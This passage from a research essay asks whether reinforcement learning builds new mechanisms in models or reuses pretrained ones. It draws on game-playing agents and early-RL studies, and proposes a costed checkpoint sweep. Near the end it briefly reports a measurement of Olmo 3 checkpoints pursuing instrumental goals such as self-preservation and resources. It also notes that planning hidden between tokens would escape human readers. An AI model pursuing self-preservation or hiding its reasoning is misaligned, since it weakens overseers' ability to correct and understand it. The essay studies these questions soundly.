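| 1 | 94.6% (33.7%) | 56.2% (31.5%) |
| 2 | 90.1% (29.8%) | 72.7% (30.9%) |
| 3 | 98.8% (27.8%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The agent seems to extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and to drop routes that turn out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues also tested checkpoints from the first 50 million moves of training. The clearer a checkpoint's maps were, the more extra levels the agent solved when it was given time to compute. This suggests that RL built the plans alongside the ability to use them.

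Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a similar network in more detail in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They found a plan inside the network that predicts the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead and influences them. At the start of a level, the agent sometimes paces in circles, which gives the network more time to compute. They showed that training rewards this habit. Reasoning models similarly write more tokens before they answer, but the Sokoban agent developed its habit without any human text about stopping to think.

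Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later worked out part of the algorithm in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). They found that certain channels of the network's state store the direction in which the agent will push a box from each square. The weights between these channels encode how each push changes a box's position, so they contain part of a model of the game. At an obstacle, the channels take negative values, which spread back along the planned route and erase its last few steps. Another route can then replace it, which is a form of backtracking that RL built from scratch.

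These results show that reward can build new computations, not only select existing ones, but they don't show how easily this would happen in a language model. A Sokoban level has 64 squares, and the network's state is a grid of the same shape, so its architecture already provides a place to store a fact about each square. Bush and colleagues also found planning in a network without recurrence and in one trained on a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general agent would learn to plan in a general environment.

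### AlphaGo with and without human games

DeepMind's Go programs come closest to a direct comparison between RL with and without pretraining. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves in human games and then improved through self-play. AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, used the same kind of loop as AlphaZero and started from random weights. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee.

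That score is weak evidence about the value of human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a different network and training method. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used a similar network and training loop but started from human games. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89 games to 11. But Master also received hand-designed descriptions of each position, so the match did not isolate the effect of starting from human play.

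DeepMind also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture purely to imitate human players. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, yet AlphaGo Zero played better within a day of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard sequences from human Go and later came to prefer some that people had not played. Agreement with human moves is therefore a poor guide to how well a network plays. It is also weak evidence that a network learned those moves from human games, since AlphaGo Zero agreed with people on many moves without having seen any of their games.

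Each of the three views can explain why Master lost. On the resistance view, habits from human games held it back. On the rebuilding view, more self-play would have removed those habits. A defender of selection could point out that the human start still produced a superhuman player, and attribute the loss to the hand-designed inputs. To choose between them, researchers would need to know which of Master's internal features came from human games and still affected its moves, and match results don't show this.

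AlphaGo, which was first trained on human games, played a famously surprising move, move 37, in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol. Schut and colleagues cite the move as an example of knowledge that only the machine had. DeepMind said the program put the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. However, AlphaGo's search could have found the move even if the network still had habits learned from human games, so the move doesn't show that RL had rebuilt the network.

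### Starting RL early in pretraining

A language model pretrained on only a little text falls between a network with no pretraining and a finished base model. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them high-quality mathematics. They ran GRPO from checkpoints saved during pretraining and compared it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and with SFT followed by RL.

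After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL already raised first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K's school word problems from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone matched SFT followed by RL, although the RL-only model never trained on worked solutions to those problems. But the 4-billion-token checkpoint had already been trained on roughly 800 million tokens of mathematics before RL, and it needed eight worked examples in its prompt to reach even 2%.

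Results from the earliest checkpoints were unreliable. According to a blog post on an earlier version of the work, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), the team ran RL four times from these checkpoints and reported the best run. At 4 billion pretraining tokens, a good run and a bad one had almost identical rewards during training, but the bad one hardly improved on new problems and its pass@32 fell. With so little structure from pretraining, RL could learn superficial patterns that earned as much reward as sound reasoning. This problem disappeared after about 10 billion tokens.

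On the harder MATH problems, RL alone improved the original model but did not match SFT. Bansal and colleagues tried two changes to pretraining. Pretraining a model with four times as many parameters raised scores before and after RL, but RL improved it no more than it had improved the original model. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the original model's pretraining made RL's gains much larger, and RL then matched SFT. Sampling more rollouts per problem did not change the final result. This fits the selection view, since RL improved the model most when pretraining had included more relevant material.

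Bansal and colleagues also found that RL applied directly to a checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, whereas RL after SFT raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. They conclude that SFT causes the narrowing that others attribute to RL. That conclusion is probably too general, because Yue and colleagues applied RL directly to Qwen2.5 base models and still found narrowing. It often appeared only after tens or hundreds of attempts, and Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32. Reweighting alone could also have raised pass@32, as with Composer 2's scores.

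On six benchmarks outside mathematics, direct RL left scores almost unchanged even when it began early, while SFT lowered them by 4 to 8 points. The study measured only scores, not the mechanisms behind them.

Early checkpoints also reach a high ratio of reinforcement learning compute to pretraining compute with little reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer runs one pass over 80,000 problems, about the size of the GSM8K-like training set, with five rollouts of 300 tokens each. For a model pretrained on 4 billion tokens, this takes about 4% of the pretraining compute, so 25 passes would match it. For a model pretrained on 50 billion tokens, the same 25 passes would take only 8%. An early checkpoint with a high ratio is therefore not a substitute for a frontier model that has had a great deal of both kinds of training.

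### Why a pretrained model is a different case

The game results show that gradient updates from reward can build a planning algorithm, which removes one possible objection to the rebuilding view. Given enough training, a language model might acquire a planning algorithm that runs in its internal computation between tokens, so people reading its output would not see it.

But the same results also suggest that reinforcement learning may have less to replace in a pretrained network than proponents of the rebuilding view expect. AlphaZero learned concepts like material and king safety because they help win games. It started from a random network, where even a crude version of such a concept is an improvement, whereas in a pretrained network a crude version would have to compete with a finished one that already earns reward.

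These games are also unusually well suited to learning from scratch. White has 20 possible first moves in chess, and a beginner playing a copy of itself wins about as often as it loses, so self-play keeps the opponent at the right level. A language model with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would write a given three-token answer about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so with a pass/fail reward it would almost never have a success to learn from. A chess program can also use the rules to simulate any continuation exactly, whereas many tasks people give language models have no fixed rules or agreed final score. Language models rely on pretraining for much of what chess programs get from search and self-play.

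AlphaZero late in training is a closer parallel to a pretrained model than AlphaZero at the start, because it already plays well. From step 128,000 to step 1,000,000, most of the concepts that McGrath and colleagues could read from the network stayed about as readable as before. There were exceptions. The match between the network and Stockfish's formula for threats rose and then fell as AlphaZero grew stronger, and Stockfish's material score became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 steps. Long RL thus kept most of the human-like concepts and revised some, perhaps because AlphaZero had found better ways to weigh threats and pieces than Stockfish's formulas. But AlphaZero's objective stayed the same throughout, whereas a language model's objective changes from predicting text to earning reward.

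## Experiments that could settle the question

Researchers could test the three views by training copies of one base model with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning (RL) and checking whether their findings about the base model still hold at each amount. A small version would cost about $80,000 on plausible assumptions. The closest existing study is the chess work of Shen and colleagues, who covered 36 combinations of pretraining and RL but measured scores and move choices, not circuits.

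### One base model, four amounts of RL

The sweep could start from a model with one billion parameters and 50 billion tokens of pretraining, the size Bansal and colleagues used. With R rollout tokens at eight operations per parameter and T pretraining tokens at six,

RL-to-pretraining ratio = 8R / 6T

For this model, a ratio of 1 means 37.5 billion rollout tokens. With 2,048 rollouts of 1,000 tokens per step, the copies with ratios of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 3 would train for about 180, 1,800, 18,000 and 55,000 steps, respectively. For comparison, R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps.

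The recipe should be the same in every copy. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that the returns to RL compute depend on the base model, the problems and the number of rollouts per problem, so if these also varied across the sweep, the results could not be attributed to the ratio. The learning rate should stay constant throughout each run. In the 600-step run by Du, Tang and colleagues, progress seemed to stop only because the schedule had reduced the learning rate. The problems, however, have to get harder as a model improves, by the same rule in every copy, or the longest runs would use most of their compute on problems that the model always solves.

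As a control, a second set of copies continues predicting text for the same amounts of compute, or 0.5, 5, 50 and 150 billion more tokens. Without this control, researchers could mistake an effect of long training for an effect of RL. For example, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that in the open model Olmo 3 7B, the error of a probe for true statements fell from 0.151 to 0.105 during a second stage of text prediction. Equal compute can still move the two sets different distances from the base model, so researchers should also compare copies at equal distances from it.

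Each ratio also needs several seeds, or repeat runs with different random numbers. Training five base models from different random weights, each with its own RL and control copies, would show whether the answer depends on chance differences in pretraining. If a measure has a standard deviation of 0.08 between seeds, the difference between five RL copies and five controls has a standard error of about 0.05. The experiment could then reliably detect a difference of 0.15 but not one of 0.05.

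### Four measurements at each checkpoint

Each copy would save about four checkpoints per tenfold increase in compute. At each one, researchers would test the tools they made for the base model against tools they make afresh:

transfer = effect of the base model's tool / effect of a fresh tool

A fresh tool is necessary because an old one can fail either when the model loses the information or when it starts to represent it differently. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested this on checkpoints of an Olmo 3 model from 2,400 steps of RL on code. The model read a list that paired names with tasks, and a probe was used to predict the right task for one name from the model's activations. Accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4% with the probe fitted to the base model, and from 86.4% to 79.2% with a probe refitted at each checkpoint. The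 old probe alone would therefore have suggested about twice as much loss as the refitted probe showed. Transfer, the old probe's accuracy divided by the refitted probe's, was about 0.90.

Steering vectors need the same comparison, with the vector both added and removed, because adding the base model's refusal direction could trigger refusal in a later model that doesn't depend on that direction to refuse.

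To test whether a circuit persists, researchers would run the base model's circuit alone in each trained model, as Prakash and colleagues did, and compare its performance with that of random circuits of the same size. They should also delete the circuit from each trained model and see whether performance falls, since a model may keep a circuit it no longer relies on. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites research in which preference training led a model to bypass a pretrained ability without removing it.

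The fourth measurement removes components that appeared during RL:

surviving gain = (score after removal − base score) / (RL score − base score)

If the base model scores 20%, the RL model 70% and the RL model without its new components 60%, then 80% of the gain survives. A high figure means little if the search missed the new components. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss small changes, so *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version that concentrates on the difference between two models. Researchers could also plant a known computation, such as an invented arithmetic operation, in one copy of the model and check that their search finds it.

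Joining the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another can show where a change happened. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used this method to study why post-training made models worse at judging whether a German text was AI-written, even though probes could still tell the texts apart. In two models with checkpoints for each stage, the change came during supervised fine-tuning. It depended on weights in the early layers but mainly affected how the model turned its representation into an answer. In the sweep, if base layers still worked when joined to layers from a ratio-3 copy, that would be good evidence that RL had preserved their function.

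Each of these tests should cover problems the base model nearly always solves, problems it sometimes solves, and problems it never solved in thousands of attempts. The rebuilding view predicts large changes only where the base model still fails.

### What each view predicts

Selection and resistance both predict that old mechanisms survive, so the experiment needs a task on which their predictions differ. Researchers could create one with a length penalty that gives direct calculation more reward than written working. They would first confirm that the base model can learn direct calculation from examples. If a copy trained with RL keeps writing out its steps, they would train it on the same examples. If it learns from them as fast as the base model did, RL probably failed to sample direct calculation. If it learns much more slowly, it has become resistant to change.

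| Measurement at ratios of 1 and 3 | Selection | Rebuilding | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer of probes and steering vectors | close to the control | low on problems learned during RL | close to the control |
| Performance of the base circuit alone | high | low on hard problems, high on easy ones | high, but total scores stop rising |
| Gain surviving removal of new components | most of it | little of it | most of a small gain |
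| Response to a better method | adopts it if its parts already exist | adopts it, building parts if necessary | keeps the old method despite lower reward |
| Change in transfer as the ratio rises | levels off | speeds up once easy gains run out | stays small throughout |

The following numbers are invented to show how a result might look on hard problems. In the two circuit columns, the base model's value is 1.

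| Ratio | Steering transfer | Base circuit alone, RL copies | Base circuit alone, control | Surviving gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

These results would favour rebuilding. At a ratio of 3, the base circuit has lost 52 points in the RL copies but only 10 in the control, so about 42 points of the loss come from RL rather than from long training itself. Removing the new components also eliminates most of the gain.

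If steering transfer fell to 0.55 but 85% of the gain survived removal, RL would probably have connected old components in new ways, and only the weak version of persistence would hold. If transfer fell just as much in the control, RL would not be the cause. If the base circuit stayed near 0.90 in both sets, researchers would need the length-penalty task to distinguish selection from resistance.

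### Why a smooth trend can mislead

In the invented results, a researcher who stopped at a ratio of 0.1 would have seen the base circuit lose 0.05 over a tenfold increase in compute. A straight line through those two measurements, on a log scale of compute, predicts 0.83 at a ratio of 1 and 0.81 at 3, far above the 0.70 and 0.48 in the table.

A real network could depart from the line in this way if a new mechanism starts small and grows exponentially. Suppose the mechanism does 0.01% of the causal work at first, and training raises its log-odds by 8 for each unit of the ratio. Its share is only 0.02% at a ratio of 0.1, but reaches 23% at 1 and more than 99.9% at 3. No measurement with ordinary noise would detect the mechanism in the first two copies.

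Pretraining provides a real example of a change that earlier checkpoints didn't reveal. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tracks how often a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gives a label on prompts where it should withhold one. The rate was 60 to 73% at three checkpoints up to 315 billion tokens, and 3 to 17% at three checkpoints from 839 billion tokens onwards. The checkpoints are too widely spaced to show how abrupt the change was.

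Trends can also reverse. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) measures how often Olmo 3 checkpoints pursue instrumental goals, such as resources or self-preservation, which help with almost any aim. The rate was 25% after supervised fine-tuning and 46% at step 200 of RL, but only about 12% in the final model. With 76 test tasks, some of the change between checkpoints is noise, but anyone who stopped measuring at step 200 would have wrongly concluded that RL raised the rate.

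The gains in short runs are also mostly easy ones. The copy with a ratio of 0.01 would train for only 180 steps, so its results could hardly distinguish the three views.

Extrapolation would be reasonable if the trend covered at least a hundredfold range of ratios, included copies that had used up the easy gains, and correctly predicted a result in advance. Even a smooth trend that ends at a ratio of 0.1 is weak evidence about a model at 1. Researchers could fit a curve to results at ratios from 0.01 to 1, publish its prediction for 3, and only then train the copies at that ratio. If the prediction held in models of several sizes, it would justify extrapolating perhaps another factor of three, to a ratio of about 9, with the same recipe. That range would include Composer 2.5, whose ratio is at most about 5.7.

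### Why frontier models are poor evidence

Frontier models have high ratios of RL compute to pretraining compute, but their developers often put material from earlier RL into pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) included thinking traces (written-out reasoning) in mid-training to prepare the model for later stages. If an RL-trained model wrote such traces, a new base model can acquire the products of RL by learning to predict them.

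Suppose RL teaches one model to check its answers in an unusual way. The developer adds that model's solutions to the mid-training data for a second model, whose base version develops a feature for that way of checking. RL then strengthens the feature. A researcher who compares the second model before and after RL will correctly find that RL reused an existing feature, but the feature exists only because of RL on the first model.

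Distillation has the same effect more directly. The supervised data for one branch of Olmo 3 draws on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). Even a developer that avoids distillation may pretrain on web pages that contain other companies' model outputs, which are often unlabeled.

Researchers testing whether a map of a base model will still work after RL can treat anything present just before RL began as inherited, whatever its origin. But testing what RL can build requires a base model whose data contains no text from RL-trained models, so the sweep should use a base trained on text from before the first public reasoning models in 2024.

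Missing information makes both questions harder to answer. Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B has no public base model to compare it with, and that the main open-weight models for RL research don't come with their pretraining or mid-training data. If that data contains the test problems, RL with random rewards can work as well as RL with correct ones, because RL only has to bring out memorised answers. When a developer discloses neither its data nor the checkpoint from just before RL, researchers can't tell from the finished model which stage produced a mechanism.

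### What open checkpoints allow now

Olmo 3 is the most useful open series for these experiments. Ai2 published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for each stage of its 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models. At 7 billion parameters, Ai2 trained the RL-Zero branches with RL directly from the base model, with separate versions for mathematics, code and other tasks, and later trained two of them for longer. Researchers could compare these with the Think branch, which had supervised and preference training before RL, to test whether RL reuses mechanisms from pretraining or from fine-tuning. The comparison would be imperfect because both branches start from a base model that was already trained on thinking traces.

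Even the longest of these runs has a low ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute. Ai2 pretrained the 32-billion-parameter model for 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and 35 days on 1,024, then extended its best RL run by 21 days on 224 GPUs. The extension used about 12% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. Pretraining ran at 41% of the GPUs' peak speed, so if RL ran at 5 to 20%, the extension took about 1 to 6% as many operations. Experiments on Olmo 3 can therefore show whether the tests work and what happens at the low end of the sweep.

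Checkpoints from an open series don't always form a single line of training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) explains that Ai2 made the final 7B and 13B OLMo 2 base models by merging several mid-training runs. A change at the merge may therefore not be a result of learning. *Coopshift* (2026), which compares released models from seven families at three stages each, warns that the public InternLM2-7B is not the parent of the fine-tuned version, because the public model had additional pretraining. Using it as the base would mix the effects of two kinds of training.

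Ai2's newest suite, Olmicro, suits the control better. It has five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, according to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026). Ai2's *Olmicro* lists the full training state as part of the release, so researchers can continue pretraining almost exactly as Ai2 would have. RL straight from the largest base model raised its MATH-500 score from 37.4% to 77.3%, which gives researchers a large gain to explain. However, four out of five layers are recurrent and have no ordinary attention, so researchers would need to adapt methods that look for circuits of attention heads.

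Older models were not pretrained on text from reasoning models, but they may be too weak. The Pythia suite dates from 2023, and *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) calls it one of the most widely used of its kind. But Pythia-1.4B performed at chance on the in-context learning task above at all six checkpoints tested.

Researchers could start most quickly with the chess models that Shen and colleagues have published, applying the circuit and removal tests to them before paying for a new sweep. In the best compute allocations for the 20-million-parameter model, RL took up to 32% of the total, or about 0.47 times the pretraining compute. The results might not hold for language, since the chess models use only 81 tokens and every puzzle has a single correct solution.

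### What a sweep would cost

The $80,000 estimate assumes chips that have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and cost $2 per hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues use for an H100. It also assumes that pretraining reaches 40% of peak speed and RL 5%. Pretraining the one-billion-parameter base takes 3 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 210 GPU-hours. An RL run with a ratio of 1 takes the same number of operations, but at the lower speed it needs about 1,700 GPU-hours and costs roughly $3,400.

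| Part of the experiment | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining five base models | 1,100 | $2,100 |
| RL at four ratios for each base | 34,600 | $69,000 |
| Continued pretraining with equal compute | 4,300 | $8,700 |
| Total | 40,000 | $80,000 |

This estimate excludes measurements, failed runs and researchers' time. It depends most on the assumed speed of RL. Shen and colleagues needed about 160 GPU-hours for 2,000 RL steps on a 50-million-parameter model, which works out to at most 1% of peak speed. At 1%, the whole sweep would cost about $360,000.

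Larger models would cost much more. For Olmo 3 7B, a single run with RL compute equal to pretraining compute would take 460,000 GPU-hours if RL ran at 20% of peak speed and 1.8 million if it ran at 5%, or about $0.9 million to $3.7 million.

Frontier model developers have already paid for runs of this kind. If they kept the checkpoint from just before RL and about ten later ones, they could make all four measurements without training another model. Outside researchers could write the tests and record their predictions. A developer could then run the tests internally and publish the results against the ratio of RL to pretraining compute, without releasing its weights or total compute. It would also have to disclose whether its pretraining and mid-training data included text from RL-trained models, so that others could interpret the results.
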